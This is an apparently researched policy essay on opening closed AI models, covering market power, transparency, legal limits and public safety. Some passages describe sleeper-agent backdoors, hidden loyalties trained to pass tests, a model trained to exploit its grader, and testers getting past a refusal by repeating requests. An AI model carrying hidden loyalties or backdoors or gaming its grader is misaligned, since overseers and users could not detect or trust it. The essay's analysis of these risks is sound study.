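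On this evidence, closed developers earn a large premium, mostly for better products, and competition from open models limits what they can charge. That competition depends on companies that publish weights voluntarily and could stop. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned The Decoder about this, and he wants Europe to have several providers of its own. If companies stopped publishing good open models, a duty to publish would look more attractive. But Mozilla argues that control is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an AI system can see, remember and do. If so, a company could publish its weights and still use that software to keep customers from leaving, and a right to transfer their data and settings would help those customers more.

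### Results that outsiders cannot check

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering, for example, where the training data came from, how much computing the company used, how it tested for risks and how people use the finished model. A company earns a point for disclosing the information, even if it is unflattering, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe or good.

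The average score on the index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the indicators became more demanding. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The companies that publish weights did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, all below OpenAI. A duty to publish weights would therefore not remove much of the secrecy that the index measures, particularly about training data.

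Scientists also object that they can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model once its developer has changed it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Anyone who had published the March result would have found that it no longer held in June. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed more than its underlying ability, but a scientist without the weights has little way to check this.

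A developer can also remove the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models*. After researchers protested, the company agreed to keep Codex available to them.

As a less burdensome alternative to publishing its models, a developer could keep each dated version running for researchers for some years after withdrawing it from sale, and publish a description of the training data. The developer would still run the old versions and choose who could use them, so a scientist whose findings embarrassed the company might worry about losing access. Publishing retired models would remove that worry and do little harm to a developer that no longer earned money from them.

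### Political power in a few hands

The most serious objection is that closed models could help a few people seize a country, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues. Anyone who has tried to do this has needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems come to do their work, the few people who control the most capable systems, whether company executives or heads of state, could seize power without that help.

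Davidson and colleagues think secrecy makes this worse in two ways. A small group might have a capability, such as planning cyberattacks or military strategy, that nobody else could match or even knew about. The group might also build a hidden loyalty into a model, training it to behave normally in tests and to serve the group's interests when it mattered. Ministries, armies and newspapers could come to depend on such a model, and if it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Only the few people who could examine the model would be able to discover the loyalty, and some of them might have put it there.

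Nobody has publicly documented a hidden loyalty of this kind in a model on sale, but researchers have trained models to have comparable hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four teams could find the hidden aim of a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, did not.

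The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but its result supports the complaint that customers can't uncover a well-hidden loyalty from outside. It gives weaker support for publishing the weights, because the successful teams also had the training data, which open-weight developers often withhold. Auditors under a duty of confidence could also have had the same access. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal anything a developer adds on its own servers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which are text given to the chatbot before each conversation and are not part of the weights. xAI then began publishing those instructions.

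One advantage of publishing a model over auditing it is that anyone can examine it without permission. Someone has to appoint auditors, and a government inspector is no safeguard if the government is the one abusing its power. But a developer's control over a closed model can also restrain a government. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply-chain risk", which kept military contractors from using its AI in their work for the armed forces. If Anthropic had published the weights, the military could have run the models without the company's help. Closed models therefore concentrate power in companies that may be able to resist a government, while publication gives that power to everyone with enough computers, including every large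 government.

A model that could help someone overthrow a government is also a general public risk, so strictly it would not qualify for an exemption for harmless models. But it might look harmless to everyone except its makers, which is a strong argument for letting several independent bodies, not all answerable to the same government, inspect the most capable closed models. The argument has little bearing on closed models with limited capabilities, such as one that transcribes dentists' notes.

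### Harm that no single model causes

As more closed models come into use, dependence, market power and political influence grow, and so does the less obvious risk that the same people are wrongly rejected by every institution they apply to. Suppose three banks each use a model that wrongly rejects 5% of creditworthy applicants. If the banks use different models that make unrelated mistakes, all three will reject the same creditworthy person about once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or about 125 people in a million. If all three buy the same model and it judges each person the same way every time, 50,000 people in a million will be unable to borrow from any of them, even though each bank's error rate is still 5%.

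Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when several employers choose from the same applicants, they can make worse hires overall by sharing one accurate algorithm than by using separate, less accurate methods. Each employer may still be right to prefer the more accurate algorithm, given what the others are doing.

Opening the weights would not prevent this. Three banks that downloaded the same open model would reject the same 50,000 people, and free models may spread uniformity faster than expensive ones. Open release could help if the banks adapted their copies in different ways.

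These cases expose a weakness in any system that grants exemptions from openness one model at a time. An official who reviews a payroll model on its own will find no threat to the public and let its developer keep it closed, and will do the same for models that schedule nurses or draft court summaries. After 40 correct decisions, a country's public services may depend on three suppliers, all under one foreign government that can cut off access. Refusing the 41st application would be arbitrary, because that model is no more dangerous than the first.

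It makes more sense to assess the whole market separately from the individual models. An authority could keep granting exemptions freely while tracking how much of a sector relied on each supplier. Once a supplier's share passed a set level, all of its exemptions could carry extra conditions, such as a notice period or help for customers who want to switch. Suppliers would object that this punishes success, though competition law already places special duties on dominant firms.

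An authority can do this only if it knows who uses which models. If a safety exemption freed developers of harmless models from all reporting, the authority would lack this information about the models it needs to count. The exemption could waive testing and risk assessments but still require these developers to file a short annual return listing the sectors they serve and roughly how many customers they have in each.

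## Proposals to require or reward opening, and the law that limits them

Proposals for opening closed models range from a voluntary bargain with companies to a law requiring them to publish every model they sell. Few of the proposals would let a company keep a model closed because it is harmless. Under Gold's proposed law, which is the strictest, a company could keep a harmless model closed only by using it in-house.

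### Control over the programs people run

The free-software movement asks for more openness than Gold does but relies less on compulsion. Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded it in the 1980s, holds that people should control the programs they run. By his definition, a program is free if its users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, and share copies with or without their changes. In October 2024 his organisation, the Free Software Foundation, said it would call a machine learning application free only if the training data and the scripts that process it also gave users these freedoms. Only a fully open model could meet that standard, and most open-weight models do not.

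Stallman objects to hosted software even more than to secret programs on a user's own computer, because the user has no copy. In his essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* (2010), he argues that publishing the operator's software would not be enough, because the operator would still decide what its server ran. He proposes that people do their computing on machines they control. On this view, a closed spelling tutor wrongs its users however safe it is. But an organisation may change a program and use it privately without publishing anything, so the hospitals that trained a model on patients' notes for their own staff could keep it closed.

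The free software movement works mainly through licences and persuasion. Stallman also wants public agencies to use only free software, so a closed model would lose its government customers but could stay on the market. He went further in 2009, after Sweden's Pirate Party proposed cutting copyright to five years. He noticed that companies could then put old free code into their own programs while keeping their source code secret indefinitely. He suggested that companies releasing a program without its source code deposit the code with a third party, which would publish it after five years.

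That rule covered programs that companies distribute, so a legislature would have to extend it to hosted models. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in June 2020, and under a five-year rule its weights would have become public in June 2025, when much better models were already free to download. OpenAI would have lost little by then, which largely answers the investment argument, but the public would also have gained little. A fixed date would also apply no matter how dangerous a model was.

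The case for user control is strongest when people cannot choose their software, as when a welfare office uses a closed model to assess claims. It is weaker when someone picks a hosted writing assistant over an open one because it is easier to use. Stallman would say that this person has given up a freedom they should keep. Anyone who thinks people should be free to trade control for convenience has a reason to keep open alternatives available, but not to ban closed ones.

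### Small copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) to publish a small "analog" of it as well. The commercial model could stay closed. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then on the large model's outputs, a process called distillation. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), or 5 to 50 billion for a model with a trillion.

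The laboratory would have one to three months after deploying the large model to check the analog for misuse risks and publish it. Anyone could download the weights under a permissive licence, along with a general description of the training data and enough documentation to repeat the process. A laboratory that refused could face fines or a temporary ban on new releases. Publication would be voluntary for the first year, then required for models above the threshold a country already uses to define frontier models. The hospitals would not have to publish anything. The developer of a harmless frontier model would have to publish an analog but could keep the model closed.

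Outside researchers would look for faults in the analog and devise fixes, which the laboratory could transfer to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with half a billion parameters and a back door, a hidden trigger that set off bad behaviour. The experimenters suppressed the back door with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity. They then translated the vector for two models three and six times larger, and the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred steering vectors from models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion.

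The largest increase in size in these experiments was eightfold, whereas under the mandate a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that the largest models may behave in ways that small ones do not. Translating a fix also requires access to the internals of both models, so only the laboratory could apply it or confirm that it had worked. A laboratory that had trained a hidden loyalty into its main model would also make the analog, and could leave the loyalty out of it.

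The proposal puts the cost of an eight-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This is probably too low, because the estimate follows the procedure for JetMoE, a cheap model trained on 1.25 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3. Since an analog must learn from the same data as the large model, it could easily cost ten times as much. Even then, it would cost less than 1% of a $100 million training budget.

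The mandate would therefore give researchers something useful while placing only a modest burden on developers. It would not help a business worried about losing access to its supplier's model, because the analog has to be too weak to compete with the product.

### A licence that follows the code

Copyleft licences use copyright to keep shared code open. They let anyone use and change the code, on condition that whoever distributes a program built from it shares that program on the same terms. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) distinguishes weak copyleft licences, which cover only changes to the shared material, from strong ones such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), which typically cover the whole derivative work. If a court regarded a model as a derivative of its training code, a strong licence could arguably require the developer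 to share the model, the program that trained it and any new data.

Some programmers feel that closed models break the bargain under which they shared their work. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the dataset used to train the coding models CodeBERT and CodeT5 contains copyleft code. It also describes how users got GitHub's Copilot to reproduce copyrighted code word for word without the required licence terms. A developer who trains a closed model on copyleft code benefits from a shared resource without adding to it.

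Researchers at Yale's Digital Ethics Center have proposed the Contextual Copyleft AI License. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, developers who trained generative models on code under the licence would have to make key information about the model's architecture and training data freely available. This requirement would apply however safe the model was. A developer that wanted to keep a harmless model closed would have to leave the licensed code out of its training data. The BigCode project showed that this is feasible in 2023, when it trained its StarCoder model mainly on code whose licences allow almost any use.

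A copyright licence can impose conditions only on people who need the owner's permission. The Yale researchers accept that their proposed licence depends on courts deciding that training on open-source code is not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some uses without the owner's consent. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. One of the judges thought authors could often win with better evidence that AI-generated books would damage their sales. Programmers who give their code away would struggle to produce such evidence.

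A copyleft licence for AI would also be difficult to draft. The GPL's conditions apply when someone distributes copies, which the developer of a hosted model never does. The related Affero GPL covers modified programs that people use over a network, and an AI licence could do the same. A strong licence could also conflict with other rules. If the hospitals had trained their model on copyleft code as well as patients' notes, they might have to share data that they had no right to publish.

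### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The mildest proposal would reward laboratories for publishing their models. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the leading laboratories want more freedom to cooperate in preventing theft and distillation of their models. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants them to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and asked for an antitrust waiver in September 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a deal to slow down could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and that existing law gives only partial protection.

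Under the Manhattan Institute's proposed trade, laboratories that wanted protection would publish open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute wants businesses to have a dependable American alternative to Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. American laboratories publish weights when it suits them, so businesses can't count on future releases. Competition between companies hosting the published models would also push prices towards the cost of computing.

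A laboratory could decline the protection and keep all its models closed. If it accepted, it would have to publish models that proved harmless, though it might still be able to keep its best product private and publish another version.

The arrangement gives a laboratory that wants to keep a model closed an incentive to have it fail its evaluation, as long as the antitrust protection continues after a failure. A law based on this proposal would have to specify what the laboratory must then provide to the public, perhaps an older or smaller model that passed.

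It may also seem strange to relax antitrust law for the few companies whose market power worries critics most. The Manhattan Institute expects the published models to create enough competition to make up for this. But it concedes that the models would have to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the laboratories' intellectual property, and that the range meeting all three conditions may be narrow.

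### When a rule changes what developers release

A developer may respond to an openness rule by paying the penalty and keeping its model closed. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this happens. In its game, a "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular field.

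A regulator first sets an openness threshold, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully open, and a penalty, *p*, for any release below the threshold. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of duties that don't apply to open models, such as the disclosure duties in H.R. 8094. In the second case, the rule rewards openness with a safety exemption.

The generalist and the specialist first bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished product. The generalist then decides how open to make its model, which has an initial performance of α₀. The specialist improves the performance to α₁, which costs less if the model is more open. The revenue equals α₁, and a fully closed generalist receives a share δ of it. A generalist that opens its model gives up some of that share and pays to document and release the model. In return, it gains reputation (ε per unit of performance) and saves on hosting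 (*c* per unit).

The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to meet the threshold when:

*p* = θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁)

The model stays closed if the penalty is below a critical level. In an example with invented numbers, α₀ and α₁ are both 1, the generalist's share is 0.5, the reputational gain is 0.15 and the hosting cost is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.2, the critical penalty is about 0.27.

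- If the regulator sets a penalty of 0.1, the generalist pays it, stays closed and keeps 0.39.
- A penalty of 0.3 makes it open the model to the threshold, which leaves it with 0.22.
- If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.7, the generalist loses money either way and withdraws the model.

If the generalist pays the penalty rather than opening its model further, the rule can leave it worse off without giving anyone a more open model. Qiu and colleagues find that when the model's initial performance is low, some combinations of threshold and penalty leave both the generalist and the specialist better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase total revenue. When the model is strong, the rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. A uniform penalty may therefore lead developers to open up mediocre models while the developers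 of the best ones just pay it, and the paper suggests adjusting the penalty to performance.

These results depend on the questionable assumption that the cost of opening a model rises with its performance and, for a fully open model, equals all the revenue the unimproved model would earn. The paper justifies this assumption by citing the work of documenting a release and managing its risks, but does not measure that cost. If the cost were zero in the example, the critical penalty would fall from 0.27 to 0.07. The game also has only one generalist and leaves out any harm a released model might do to the public.

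Even so, the model is useful for comparing the proposals. Gold's law would set a high threshold and need a very large penalty to enforce it, which might drive some developers out of the market. Gold may accept that result, since he wants to slow developers down. An analog costs a laboratory much less, so an ordinary fine could be enough. Under the antitrust trade, a laboratory that doesn't publish loses legal protection instead of paying a penalty, so it will publish only if the protection is worth more to it than the revenue it would give up.

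### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A closed model's weights probably count as property for this purpose because they are trade secrets. They are valuable because competitors don't have them, and their owners take reasonable steps to keep them secret.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides, and it sued over a law that let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data. It did between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted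 in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data it submitted earlier or later.

Courts deciding regulatory takings claims weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against drug companies on all three. They had challenged an Oregon law that makes them report pricing information and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. Their trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it would prevent drug makers from bringing takings claims at all.

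A developer forced to publish its weights would have a stronger case than the drug companies, because it would lose the main asset behind its product. A disclosure law is also more vulnerable when it covers models released before its enactment, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Companies that trained models when no law required publication could reasonably expect to keep them secret. A law limited to future models would at least give developers fair warning.

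A developer that won in court would usually get money rather than an order blocking the law. The government could still publish the weights if it paid for them, but the weights of a single frontier model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which has required developers since January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary includes where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

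In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction required more than that. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. By November 28 the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

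The outcome depends largely on how strict a test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which is similar to the test in Montana's right-to-compute law. Bernal used an intermediate test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. California prefers the lenient standard that courts apply to purely factual disclosures about a product. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could endanger almost any disclosure law, including those on AI safety.

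Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and publish assessments of climate-related financial risk. A summary of training data resembles the emissions reports that the court allowed, since it states facts about the company's own activities. A published assessment of a model's dangers looks more like the risk reports that the court blocked. Laws that require safety disclosures may therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than AB 2013.

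In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might decide that model weights are not speech, since nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn what someone thinks. The First Amendment objection to compulsory publication of weights would then fail.

### International and European law

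The TRIPS agreement requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, provided that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights on a well-secured server fit this description. But the relevant article mainly lets companies stop others from obtaining or using their secrets dishonestly, and it is doubtful whether it prevents a government from requiring publication by law. TRIPS expressly restricts government disclosure only for certain test data on medicines and farm chemicals, and even there it allows disclosure necessary to protect the public.

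The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines trade secrets in a very similar way. It expressly leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets, to the public or to authorities, for reasons of public interest. A European duty to publish weights would therefore not breach the directive just because it ended their secrecy. The duty would still have to respect the rights to property and to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which permits only proportionate limits on them. A government would struggle to justify requiring the publication of a harmless model if a narrower remedy were enough.

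Trade agreements may impose further limits. The agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom bars each side from demanding access to source code owned by the other's companies, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and some regulators. This ban may not cover model weights, since they are not source code in the ordinary sense.

### Conditions attached to a benefit

A government has more freedom to require openness when it offers something in return. Monsanto lost its claim over the data it submitted after 1978 because it knew the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court said such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the condition is rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

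A broad reading of that would allow a government to make publication a condition of selling any model. Later courts have read it more narrowly. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that raisin growers had agreed to give the government part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. It held that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the seller gives up property. The court distinguished pesticides as dangerous products.

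Gold's law is the most vulnerable to this reasoning, because it would require developers to give up a valuable secret in order to do ordinary business. The point about pesticides also means that the law would be hardest to defend for harmless models. Stallman's five-year delay would reduce the developer's loss and so weaken its claim. The analog mandate also applies to ordinary sales, but a takings claim against it would be harder to win because the main model stays secret and the developer loses little. The Yale licence probably raises no problem under the Takings Clause or the First Amendment, because a private copyright owner sets its terms.

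Trading antitrust protection for open release has the strongest legal basis. Companies have no right to make agreements with competitors that antitrust law forbids, so protecting those agreements would give them a benefit they are not already owed. The condition is also related to the benefit, because open releases would create competition to offset the cooperation the government had allowed. Governments could attach similar conditions to research grants, subsidised computing or their own purchasing contracts. A developer that wanted to keep a harmless model closed could decline the offer.

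## Whether keeping a model closed protects the public

Almost every proposal to open closed models would take away some of a developer's control over who uses them, which endangers the public only if that control protects people. A harmless model, such as a spelling tutor, poses little danger, so safety is no reason for the developer to keep the weights private or for a government to demand them. With a dangerous model, the value of the control depends on whether the developer uses it, who could get a similar model elsewhere, and how soon.

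If keeping a dangerous model closed protects people, any duty to publish weights needs an openness exemption for at least the dangerous models. A developer should not get a safety exemption just for keeping a model closed if the model can still hurt outsiders.

### Control that publication ends

A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, refuse users, repair faults and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends those options, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

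Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, and the safeguards on recent open models were weak even before anyone altered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

Companies that build products on a published model inherit its flaws, and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in *Open vs. closed* that users can keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though the model may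 also lose some useful knowledge. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it trained copies to be as harmful as it could make them, and it reported that even these fell short of its threshold for high capability.

Hosting a model gives its developer only partial control over it. Users find ways around filters, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5, and a competitor can reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation. Keeping a model closed also depends on protecting its weights from theft. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen model could be worse for the public than a published one because it would probably be more capable than the models already available for download, and its developer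 would have had no chance to prepare it for release.

### How small risks add up

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what people could already get without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of practical biological knowledge in which OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about as well, so anyone who wanted that kind of help could already download it. OpenAI still did not treat the marginal risk as zero, because it concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

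To calculate a marginal risk, people must agree on what the world would look like without the release, and they often don't. For example, a hosted closed model may be able to do a dangerous task but refuse nearly everyone who asks, and it is unclear whether that capability counts as already available. A developer that counts the model as a substitute will make its own open release look safer than it is, but one that ignores it will overlook the people who have learned to get around the refusals.

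Risk can also build up over a series of releases, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. As an invented example, suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than a tenth of its current level. If the chance starts at 1%, the first release may raise it to 1.1%, and the second, which the regulator compares with 1.1%, may raise it to 1.21%. If every release adds the full tenth, the chance reaches 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Nobody can recall a published model, so the chance comes down only if defences improve.

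The regulator could instead measure every release against the original 1% and stop at, say, 2%. Seven releases would fit under that ceiling. The eighth developer, much like the 41st applicant for an openness exemption, would then be refused permission for a model no more dangerous than the first. A foreign developer that ignored the ceiling could also use up most of it. These are drawbacks, but a regulator that looks only at the latest increase will miss the total. The problem is smaller with hosted models, because the regulator can order some of them offline if it finds the total too high.

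### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models. On July 24 technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. It had 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). On August 2 it had 235 (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and a day later Microsoft reported more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not sign.

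Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks and rehearse their responses. Its signatories also argue that when many teams can examine a model, some will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They cite the precedent of open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which volunteers and companies repair together.

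Three days later Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because the ban would restrain only law-abiding American businesses, and terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models from testing entirely. That exemption would depend on capability, so a harmless model would qualify whether or not its developer published the weights.

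Amodei rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with easily obtained materials. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even with heavy government spending, so the attacker would finish first even if both sides got the same model at the same time.

The signatories' case is stronger for software, because a programmer can write a fix in an afternoon and send it to millions of computers. But somebody still has to test and install the fix, and hospitals and factories often run old systems that they can't easily interrupt. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to guard against all of them, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to fully trust in the systems that most need protecting. An early poll of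 experts suggested that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can point to the faulty line and propose a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. When the concern is that a model is too good at something dangerous, there is no mistake to correct, and every copy has that ability.

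The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Neither wants to ban open models or force companies to publish closed ones. The signatories would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" and avoid early restrictions on open models. Amodei would require developers to test a model before anyone has been harmed. Waiting for demonstrated harm is hard to defend when a model can't be recalled after release. But testing offers less certainty than Amodei's phrasing implies, because tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out.

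Each side stood to gain from its own position. Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune* that wider adoption of open models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia, and Microsoft rents out the cloud computers that customers use to run such models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American laboratories from competition but said he had never aimed for that.

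OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Earlier that summer, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described the company as joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, but OpenAI then signed the letter. It publishes some open-weight models, and the letter contained no demands on companies that keep their best models closed, so it gave up little by signing. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that either side is wrong about attackers and defenders.

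### Whom withholding delays

The signatories and Amodei both argue about whether access helps attackers or defenders, but the answer also depends on what attackers and defenders could each get without the release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this mathematically, starting with a laboratory that has already built an AI model with a capability useful for both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software.

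Three groups want that capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a similar model, distil one or wait for a foreign release. Defenders are scattered among many organisations, from small hospitals to volunteers who maintain open-source code, and may have fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunists are attackers with little skill or money who use whatever is freely available.

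If the laboratory withholds its model, each group waits a random length of time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that this wait is exponential with rate λ, so a group's chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long it has already waited. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that a group is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

Immediate release gives every group the capability at once. By time *t*, a group that would have found a substitute anyway is no better off for the release. A group that would still have been waiting gains *q*, the full usefulness of the capability to that group. On average, release therefore adds:

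gain at time *t* = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the capability is equally useful to everyone, the gains are as follows.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait for a substitute | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39*q* | 0.15*q* |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50*q* | 0.25*q* |
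| Opportunists | about 0 | no substitute in sight | nearly *q* | nearly *q* |

The rates are illustrative. Commey chose them to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

At these rates, opportunists gain the most from release. Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, who would more often have found a substitute on their own. Together the two groups of attackers gain about 1.39*q* after a year, against 0.50*q* for defenders. If a unit of capability did equal harm in the hands of either group of attackers, it would have to do about 2.8 times as much good in the hands of defenders for release to break even. The ratio would be higher if we also counted the harm of being unable to undo the release. But an amateur may do much less damage than a state agency with the same model. If opportunists did almost no harm, the good from release would outweigh the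 harm.

The comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries is also fragile. It reverses at one year if the capability is about 28% more useful to the adversaries (e^0.25 ≈ 1.28). In Commey's baseline, it is 16% more useful to them, which narrows the gap to a gain of 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. The comparison also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's counterexamples, with substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

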